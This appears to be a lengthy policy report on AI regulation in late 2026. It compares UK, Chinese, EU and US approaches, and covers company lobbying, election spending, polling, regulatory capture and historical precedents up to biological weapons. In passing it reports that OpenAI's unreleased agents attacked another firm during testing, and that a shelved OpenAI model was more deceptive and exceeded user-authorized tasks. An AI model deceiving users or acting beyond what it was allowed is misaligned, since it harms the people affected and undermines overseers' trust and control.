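Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain was "drawing a line in the sand". The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, had just warned him in a letter that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this highly uncertain. *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) reproduces the exchange. Burnham proposed four principles: human control at every level, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks (perhaps by evaluators inside the companies), and AI for good. He said they came partly from conversations with the companies, some of which had told him that intervention was needed.

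Six days later his business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law that would have turned the third principle into a duty. Reynolds told the BBC that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it legislated (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He said that independent testing before release should not become compulsory and that no single country could pass such a law. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, adds that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

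How likely a company is to leave depends on what the law demands. A company that already tests its models and reports incidents for the EU would spend little extra on doing the same for Britain, so leaving would lose it British customers and save it almost nothing. A British law that delayed every release for months, or required companies to give officials a copy of the model, would give them more reason to leave. Britain has about 69 million people to the EU's 450 million, which gives it less bargaining power. Reynolds's argument is therefore a fair objection to strict rules that only Britain imposes, but a weak one to copying rules that companies already follow elsewhere.

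South Korea has a smaller market than Britain but regulated without waiting for other countries. Its AI law took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the fines are tiny, and the government promised not to impose them for at least a year, so there is little evidence yet on whether a company would leave rather than comply.

Britain can also lose access to AI models without passing any law of its own. According to the Center for American Progress, US export controls took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks this year. Avoiding regulation may please the US government and the companies, but it does not give Britain a right to use the models.

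### A testing body without a law

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical specialists, while the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. Unlike the EU, Britain has no law regulating frontier AI, and the institute tests some models before release because their developers allow it. It began evaluating the newest generation of models this autumn after what the Cabinet Office calls "work with leading AI developers and the US Government", so Washington appears to have a say in the arrangement.

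In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee examined the gaps in this arrangement. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), says the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access to new models or information about incidents. Cooperation also does not guarantee that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The report identifies ten gaps in all, including the lack of power to stop a release and insufficient controls on models that companies use internally. It recommends a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

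Ministers can use the institute to prepare for law or as a substitute for it. It has given the government the expertise that Winter and Bullock want states to build before they need it, and its letter prompted the prime minister to speak. But officials now cite its voluntary access as a reason not to legislate. If they hold to that position, the institute will become an obstacle to the law it could have helped to write, and the government would be more afraid of losing that access as it improved.

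Narayan's own historical example supports the opposite conclusion. In October he praised the factory inspectorate of 1833, which began with four inspectors, because earlier laws to protect child workers had failed for lack of enforcement. He argued that a law needs skilled people behind it. But the 1833 inspectors could enter a mill without its owner's agreement, a power the AI Security Institute doesn't have over AI companies.

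### China's rules and what they omit

China began regulating generative AI before the EU or any US state did. Its interim measures on generative AI services took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion, a category that includes most chatbots, must carry out a security assessment and file details with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard, the company should keep at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. Content that violates "core socialist values" comes first on the list of risks.

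Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content, visibly and in the file's metadata. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for better monitoring of AI risks but sets no specific requirements for developers. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, partly to limit emotional dependence on them.

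The Eco-Business opinion piece *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* argues that China already has the kind of rules American executives are asking for. That is true of registration and labeling, but much less so of frontier risks. The 2023 measures exempt research and any use that doesn't serve the public in China. If a Chinese company's unreleased agents attacked another firm during a test, as OpenAI's did, these measures wouldn't cover the attack, though general cybersecurity law would still apply. A September 2025 government framework discusses loss of control, and seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, made safety commitments in December 2024, but both the framework and the commitments are voluntary.

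A general AI law might fill the gap, but China has not passed one. Its cabinet listed such a law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not 2025. In May 2026, Beijing said it was speeding up work on one, according to *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026).

China's record is evidence against the idea that a country in an AI race will fall behind if it requires any check before release. Chinese companies have faced a compulsory check for three years, and most measurements suggest that they are no further behind the US than before. Testing for political content is quicker than searching for dangerous capabilities, though, so frontier testing might slow companies down more. China's choice of what to regulate partly fits the rivalry theory, because its rules control what the public sees and mostly leave research alone.

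### What Beijing has and has not rejected

In a brief official reply to Amodei's September essay, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance of AI. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports this statement alongside comments from an academic and an industry analyst, who go further. The academic, Xin Qiang of Fudan University, said that AI governance should not become a tool to lock in existing technological advantages.

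That objection is understandable, since Amodei's plan is meant to keep China behind. A Chinese official could be very worried about losing control of AI and still reject the plan, so the rejection is weak evidence of how Beijing would answer an offer that treated both countries alike.

A post by the state broadcaster CCTV before the September talks comes closer to such an answer. The Center for American Progress reports that observers widely took it as a signal of Beijing's conditions. In the post, CCTV asked Washington to separate real security threats from technological competition and to show that any rules bind American companies as well. President Xi had earlier said that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control" at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, part of what Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) calls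 a rival governance body.

Experts who advise the Chinese government discussed the slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong around the start of December. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI strategy, wanted the pace to depend on evidence and the market, and also called for compulsory incident reporting. Kanchwala's headline misleadingly calls these men "Chinese leaders", though neither speaks for the government. Their views are still informative, because Gao's exception covers much of what Amodei fears and Congress has not passed the kind of reporting duty Gong wants.

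Bessent's claim that China won't pause may be correct, but the public record can't confirm it because Washington does not seem to have made a specific offer. Reuters reported before the September talks that the US had floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks, which is far less than a pause.

### Agreements between governments

After Xi visited Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents. Kanchwala reports that the status of both is unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in November. The precedent is discouraging, since American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and no second round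 followed under President Biden.

A hotline doesn't slow either side's AI development, so rivalry is no reason to neglect it. It does require the two sides to agree on what counts as an incident, which Gong says they have yet to do, and each government to know what has happened inside its own companies. US federal law doesn't require developers to report incidents like the July attack, so the White House might first learn of the next one from the news. Requiring developers to report such incidents to their own government would make the hotline much more useful.

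Smaller groups of governments have acted in the meantime. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and a company can decide that testing is not appropriate. It therefore requires little new from companies that already allow outside evaluators to test their models, and it does not commit companies that did not sign.

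On 23 November António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to hold governments to that deadline. Xi has urged the UN to take a leading role in regulating AI, which Trump opposes.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree on a global code. Uuk reports that the EU is also renewing its push for a global pact, hoping that the midterm elections have weakened Trump's resistance. These efforts give a government without a frontier law something to do, but they can also become a reason to wait, as when Reynolds says that no country can act alone.

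### Four governments side by side

| Government | Binding frontier duties | Main stated reason for delay | Distance from the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None in federal law; disclosure duties in some states | China would catch up | Leads |
| China | Few; registration and labeling of public services | Advisers put development first; officials object to US motives | Roughly four to eight months behind by most recent estimates |
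| European Union | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports, enforceable since August 2026 | Unfinished standards, for high-risk uses only | Its companies trail American and Chinese ones |
| United Kingdom | None; powers proposed in a cybersecurity bill | Loss of access to US models | Hosts Google DeepMind, which has a US owner |

Four cases are enough to reject the claim that rivalry alone causes delay. Britain has delayed a law for more than two years, even though it isn't competing to build the most powerful model. China, which is competing, checks chatbots before the public can use them. The cases are still consistent with a weaker claim, that rivalry makes governments reluctant to restrict frontier research in particular, because neither of the two leading countries has restricted it.

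The comparison can't establish how much each cause contributes. The EU and Britain differ in market size, when they started work on regulation and how much they could lose in a dispute with the United States. Any of these differences could explain why only the EU has a law. The EU might not pass its frontier AI rules if it were starting today. If so, its law would be better evidence that starting early helps than that governments far from the frontier are freer to regulate.

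The four cases are also connected. British ministers watch what Washington and the American companies will tolerate, and the CCTV post made rules for American companies a condition of talks about rules for Chinese ones. If Congress required testing before release, Britain could copy the requirement with little risk of losing access, and Beijing would have one less reason to refuse. The delay in Washington may therefore be causing some of the delay in London and Beijing.

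## Pressure on lawmakers: company lobbying and public opinion

American lawmakers hear about AI from companies and voters, and both leave records. Each quarter, companies must report how much they spent on federal lobbying and which subjects they lobbied on, but not which side they took. Super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, must name their donors. These disclosures let anyone compare what AI executives asked for in September 2026 with the lobbying and super PACs they were funding around that time.

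### What the companies spend in Washington

Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. The table shows each company's spending on federal lobbying across all subjects, in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 13.1 |
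| Alphabet (Google) | 16.6 | 9.4 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 5.6 |
| Nvidia | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Most of these figures come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* and *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), both by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Tech Oversight (2026), another campaign group, reproduces Issue One's figures for the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's total for 2025 comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the 2026 totals for Anthropic and OpenAI come from Golem (2026), a German technology site.

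Meta spent more than twice as much in those six months as Anthropic and OpenAI combined. But its lobbyists also worked on child safety, privacy and energy, so the total is a poor measure of its interest in frontier AI. Anthropic's increase is also hard to interpret. Axios reports that the company lobbied on AI safety standards in the second quarter, but also on export controls and defense contracts. In June the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market, which gave the company a reason to lobby whatever it thought of regulation.

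Spending kept rising in the third quarter. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the government watchdog POGO, puts the combined total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier. POGO appears to count more spending than Issue One does, so its figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table.

Industry leaders have access to government through advisory roles as well as money. Issue One reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen all have seats on a White House advisory council on AI. None of the three was among the executives who endorsed Amodei's essay in September.

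### Where the companies stood on particular bills

A company's position on a bill is better evidence of whether it wants regulation than its total lobbying spending. OpenAI, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic cautiously supported the amended bill and endorsed SB 53 a year later.

The companies disagreed again in 2025, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on states enforcing AI laws. Amodei argued against the ban in the *New York Times*. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass it. OpenAI had asked the White House that March to override state AI laws.

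Of the four leaders who backed a slowdown in September 2026, Amodei and Musk had already supported binding rules on their own companies. The other two were Hassabis and Altman, whose companies, Google and OpenAI, had spent part of 2025 trying to block the state rules closest to taking effect. Hassabis and Altman may have changed their minds since, as Amodei did about slowing down. If so, their companies' lobbyists should by now be asking lawmakers for different policies.

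*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had been lobbying on competition law. This fits their request for permission to coordinate a slowdown. Such permission would impose no duties on them.

### Election money for and against AI rules

Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies and a few of their executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the midterms. Bond and McDaniel's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) describes how the spending reflects divisions within the industry.

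Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. It started in August 2025 with around $100 million. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

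Public First, a rival network, wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, part of this network. That is about 11 times what Anthropic spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the use of its own gifts in elections. Yet Earle found that Public First Action passed $3 million to a committee supporting a congressional candidate. Both reports can be correct if that money came from other donors. The restriction also matters less than it seems to, because when Anthropic's gifts pay for policy advertising, more of the other donors' money is left for elections.

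Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Stan reports that the Leading the Future network spent more than $8.1 million against him and that Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence that voters oppose regulation. But Leading the Future's spending gives other legislators a reason to avoid writing AI laws. Sledge describes the network's strategy as copied from the cryptocurrency industry, which spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 on punishing opponents and rewarding friends.

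The clearest mismatch between public statements and political donations is Brockman's. He helped write OpenAI's November call for shared limits on AI capability, yet he is a major donor to the network that attacked Bores. A person can support limits that companies agree among themselves and still oppose state laws, and Brockman's donations are personal, so they don't establish what OpenAI wants. But a senator who reads both the essay and the donor list has good reason to doubt that OpenAI's leaders would support a bill.

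AI companies fund both sides of the debate over regulation, and some fund opposition to what their own executives have asked for. A safety campaigner quoted by POGO said that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which is untrue given Anthropic's $40 million.

### The China argument in lobbying

Several companies have used competition with China to argue for policies they wanted. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI asked for state laws to be overridden and warned that burdensome state rules could help China catch up. It also asked for the freedom to train on copyrighted work, writing that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones couldn't. When Leading the Future started that August, its organizers said they would oppose policies that helped China gain superiority in AI.

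Nvidia cites competition with China as a reason to sell more chips there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that export controls push Chinese customers toward Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. In 2025 the company opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before exporting to China. Anthropic cites the same competition as a reason for tighter export controls.

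These positions match each company's commercial interests. OpenAI needs training data and would save money if it faced fewer state laws, Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic doesn't sell chips but competes with the Chinese companies that want them. Lawmakers can't learn much about national security from these companies' arguments, because each company uses national security to support the policy that suits it.

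People with no AI models or chips to sell also make this argument. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, which objected that a US moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The institute pointed out that Alibaba's chief executive had announced plans for superintelligence, with over $53 billion in investment, shortly after campaigners called for a ban. Officials in both parties worried about China before most of these companies had lobbyists, so lobbying probably reinforced the fear rather than creating it.

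### What the companies have given up

Voluntary restraint that puts a company at a disadvantage is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, though its newest model, released earlier that month, stayed on sale.

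In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project modeled Anthropic's six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or one day for every 14 to 21 days of delay. The ratio is plausible because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research during the delay and other companies aren't waiting. It also supports the companies' claim that none of them can slow the frontier alone.

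OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized. OpenAI lost a planned release, but customers had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, since one that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions would have been a bad product.

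Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it sold shares to the public on 19 November, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial offering ever. Karpf had written in September that he thought Amodei's concern was genuine, but that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". The training delay came 11 days after the sale. If Anthropic had announced it before the sale, investors might have paid less for the shares, and the company would have borne more of the cost of the delay. *Fortune* reported that the shares stood about 45% above the offer price on 4 December, so the delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors much.

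In these cases the companies have given up weeks of progress and some sales, but not their competitive position or access to capital. Executives who believe the danger is real but that falling behind would achieve nothing would probably act this way. Executives who wanted only a reputation for caution might do the same. The delays are useful as precautions, but they don't establish the executives' motives.

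### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, partly because rules can keep competitors out. Several critics apply this to Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat quoted by Earle, said, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all his proposals happen to benefit his company. Anthropic already does the testing and auditing it wants the government to require of everyone, so a mandate would cost it little and its rivals more.

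Karpf also thinks capture could happen through hiring. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An embedded evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth as much would eventually apply for one, and until then might not want to annoy a future employer. If the evaluator's pay matched Anthropic's, the money would probably have to come from the people who fund Anthropic. He compares this arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison is a good argument for having a government agency pay the evaluators and limit when they can move to the companies they examined, but a much weaker argument against having evaluators at all.

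In October 2025, after David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, its CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that startups were among the company's most important customers and that SB 53, which it had supported, exempted smaller companies. The compute threshold and the liability rule that Anthropic favors could also burden it more than most of its competitors.

How much a testing rule favors large AI companies depends heavily on which smaller companies it exempts. Suppose the rule costs any company $2 million a year. That is 0.004% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales but 10% for a startup with $20 million, so the rule would help the large company compete against the startup. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, no covered company pays more than 0.4%. Lawmakers who fear regulatory capture can therefore remove most of this advantage by setting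 a suitable revenue threshold, without having to judge Amodei's character.

Critics are right that regulation can help large companies gain market share. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied websites before and after the EU began enforcing its data protection law in 2018. A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer outside technology vendors, and the market for those vendors had become 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. But Google hadn't designed that law. Regulation can favor large companies without regulatory capture, so an advantage to Anthropic wouldn't prove that it wrote the rules for that purpose.

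Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts' main concern about regulatory capture was that companies would bring about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that emphasize the wrong goals. Fifteen named agenda-setting, in which companies influence what policymakers discuss, as one way this happens. Contrary to a common assumption, then, companies can capture policy for their own benefit by getting bills killed as well as by asking for rules. The interviews can't measure how often capture occurs.

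Congress has passed none of the duties that Anthropic wants. It has also refused to override state laws, which Leading the Future wants it to do. However, the lack of a federal law suits Leading the Future much better than Anthropic.

### How a request for restraint can slow a law

A company's plea for regulation can backfire by arousing suspicion. In his remark about a "Trojan horse", Vance treated the request itself as a reason for doubt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans also had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Opponents of regulation can therefore attack a bill by pointing out that AI companies support it. The suspicion isn't unreasonable, but it can lead to bad decisions, because a company's support for a rule is only weak evidence that the rule is harmful.

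Voluntary promises can make a law look unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) reports survey experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Descriptions of companies that had voluntarily adopted fairly modest environmental measures made all three groups less likely to want strict government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

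The White House accord, with six major signatories, came close to that condition, and Speaker Johnson had already argued that the companies could regulate themselves. The results of environmental programs may be easier to check than those of AI safety promises, since people can often see whether a river is cleaner. I still expect the same effect with AI, because officials who want to avoid a difficult vote can point to the promises whether or not they work.

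A general request also leaves the hardest decisions to lawmakers. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. The September endorsements of Amodei's essay left lawmakers to decide which models a law would cover, who would enforce it and what would happen to state laws. Each company could later oppose a particular bill while still favoring regulation in principle, as OpenAI did with SB 1047 after asking the Senate for licensing.

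Amodei's five principles reduced this last problem for Anthropic, but they came in November, too late for the 2026 session. Endorsing the text of a bill would reduce it further, because opponents could then attack specific clauses and supporters would know what they were defending.

### How a request can speed one up

AI companies have information that governments lack. Much of what lawmakers know about the July attack on Hugging Face comes from OpenAI's disclosures and from the access it gave to METR. Anthropic's estimates of how much research its models lead are also the kind of evidence a legislature needs to justify limiting the speed of AI development. This information is selective because the companies choose what to release, but lawmakers are still better off having it.

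A company's request for restraint can also remove an objection to regulation. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, so opponents could no longer claim that every frontier company thought such a law unworkable. However, the bill's lighter requirements probably mattered more.

Calls for restraint from AI companies also help politicians defend regulation. A Republican who proposes limits on AI risks looking hostile to business, but that accusation is harder to make when four of the leading chief executives say development should slow. Burnham used this defence in Britain when he told MPs that some companies saw a need for intervention. A warning from someone who profits from the technology also carries more weight than the same warning from a campaigner, because it seems to go against the speaker's interest. Suspicion of regulatory capture weakens this effect, because people then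 have a reason to think the speaker will profit after all.

So far, the companies' requests have changed what politicians say much more than the laws they pass, but less than three months is too short to judge the full effect, especially with an election during that period.

### What voters say about speed and safety

Most Americans already wanted AI rules before the executives' September essay. According to a figure cited by Issue One, roughly 80% supported rules for AI safety and data security in 2025, even if they slowed development. Roussel and colleagues cite two polls in which 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause on AI development.

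Several organizations polled Americans again in September 2026:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Whether AI in the US is developing too fast | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| AP-NORC, same poll | Which goals the government should treat as extremely or very important | About 80% for human control, slightly under 50% for competing with China |
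| Quinnipiac, published 30 September | Whether to require independent safety standards, even if this slows AI | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | What US AI companies should do | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Politico, published 16 September | Whether to slow down and potentially fall behind other countries, to reduce the risk | Split |

The AP-NORC poll, which had a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was moving too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The ranking of China comes from Ortutay and Sanders (2026), *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

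The Politico poll is the exception. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were divided over whether to accept falling behind to reduce that risk. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

Much of the difference between the polls comes from how the questions were worded. AP-NORC respondents could call every goal very important because they didn't have to choose between human control and competing with China. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development as a drawback, but not who might benefit from it. Politico made people choose between safety and the lead in AI. Support for caution seems to fall sharply when a question mentions losing ground to other countries, so officials who cite China are not simply ignoring the public.

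But these are separate polls about different policies, so the fall might have other causes. People may want safety standards and still oppose a general slowdown. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the respondents about mandatory testing alone and the other half about mandatory testing that might help China catch up. Repeating this for incident reports and for a pause would also be useful. If voters reason as the measurements of the AI gap suggest they should, mentioning China would greatly reduce support for a pause but barely reduce support for incident reports.

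### What the midterms showed about the issue's weight

Polls don't show whether people will vote on their preferences. The November midterms gave some evidence, mostly about data centers. Voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports. A Gallup poll cited by Campaign Legal Center had found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, mainly because of the environment and their quality of life. People clearly vote on AI when it affects their electricity bill or their neighborhood, but that doesn't mean they would vote on whether companies have to report incidents.

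Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its largest sum on a competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First described election night as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But most Republicans supported by either network lost, including those Public First supported, which suggests that voters were choosing between parties rather than positions on AI safety.

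The networks' overall record is no better as a measure of public opinion. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats, but Sledge calculates from pre-election filings that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Donations to candidates in safe seats can earn the donors gratitude, but those candidates would win anyway, so their victories don't show whether voters agree with the donors. Sledge attributes the retreat from close races to the industry's growing unpopularity. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

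### Why broad support need not produce a law

Large majorities often fail to get the laws they want. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, compared public opinion with the outcome of 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. Even when 80% of Americans favored a change, the government adopted it within four years only about 43% of the time. They concluded that organized business interests and affluent citizens had much more independent influence than average citizens. Later researchers objected that the rich and the middle class agree about most policies, which makes it hard to tell whose opinion mattered. That dispute doesn't affect the 43% figure, which means a federal AI law might not pass even with 86% support and no argument about China.

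Legislators may avoid a popular AI safety bill partly because they respond to votes that might change. In a hypothetical district with 300,000 voters, 86% support such a bill. If 1% of those supporters would switch their vote over it, a legislator who backs it would gain about 2,600 votes. If backing it also provokes an $8 million advertising campaign that turns 2% of all voters against the legislator, the loss would be 6,000 votes. The advertisements needn't mention AI. A legislator who wants to be reelected would then avoid the bill, and would do so more readily after watching what happened to Bores.

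The weak results in November may have reduced that threat, although Leading the Future still has just over $20 million. Its money also matters less if voters come to see AI safety as part of the same issue as data centers and jobs, which they already vote on. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control.

Neither party yet has much to gain from AI as an issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Only 31% approved of how Trump was handling it. A party that can't expect credit for passing a law has little reason to compromise on issues such as state preemption to pass it. But the adults who trust neither party are a large group for either to win over, and the Democrats, who will control both chambers from January, have the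 better opportunity to do so.

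## Earlier technologies: what happened when restraint was proposed

It is too early to say whether the next Congress will pass an AI law, but people have asked governments to restrain other powerful technologies, and most of those requests have had time to succeed or fail. Five useful cases are nuclear energy, biological weapons, recombinant DNA, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and social media. In the last two, a leading company asked for rules on its own products.

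### Nuclear energy: who disarms first

In March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority for nuclear energy. The authority would have owned every uranium mine in the world, overseen all nuclear plants and licensed peaceful uses, according to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from the Los Alamos laboratory. According to HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced*, the committee saw "no prospect for security" in a ban that relied only on inspectors. A reactor built for electricity can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have had to guess what its owner intended.

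Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations that June, made it much tougher. According to the US Department of Energy, he insisted on "immediate and certain" punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would begin destroying its bombs only after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries give up their bombs first and set up controls afterwards.

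Both plans would have left one side exposed. Baruch's put inspection first, so the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed first, without knowing whether the Soviet Union was secretly building a bomb, as it in fact was. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of 1946, but Soviet opposition in the Security Council defeated it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

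Oppenheimer, the main author of the Acheson–Lilienthal report, later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". Summerscales adds that Soviet officials had been cautiously interested in the original report. But Stalin already had spies at Los Alamos and his own bomb program, so a gentler plan would probably have failed too. The Soviets complained that Baruch's plan would preserve American dominance, and a Chinese academic made a similar complaint about Amodei's essay.

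Congress acted fast at home, passing the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act gave the federal government ownership of all bomb material and kept private companies from owning reactors until 1954. One of its purposes was to keep nuclear secrets from other countries. Fear of a rival therefore helped pass the domestic law as well as defeat the international agreement.

### Biological weapons: what happened when one side stopped

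Anyone who argues that a country should stop first has to address the history of biological weapons. On 25 November 1969, after a review of about six months, President Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons program. His advisers doubted the weapons' military value, and the United States had little need for them because it had nuclear weapons. It destroyed its biological weapons stockpiles in 1971 and 1972.

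The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but does not provide for inspections. In written testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) says that American and Soviet negotiators removed on-site verification from a British draft. Other historians dispute that the draft contained it.

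At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a large expansion of its biological weapons program. The program grew to between 40 and 50 facilities. Some of these together could have started producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed bad meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until the director of a Soviet laboratory defected in October 1989. American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed Moscow about the program up to 15 times in little over a year, without success. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the program existed.

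Gan notes that successful agreements between rivals have relied on terms that each side could check, and this treaty had no such terms. A country that had stopped couldn't easily prove it. American agencies made the problem worse by using a double agent to tell Moscow that the US program was secretly continuing, until officials ended the deception in 1971. Leitenberg concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that the deception did not influence the Soviet decision.

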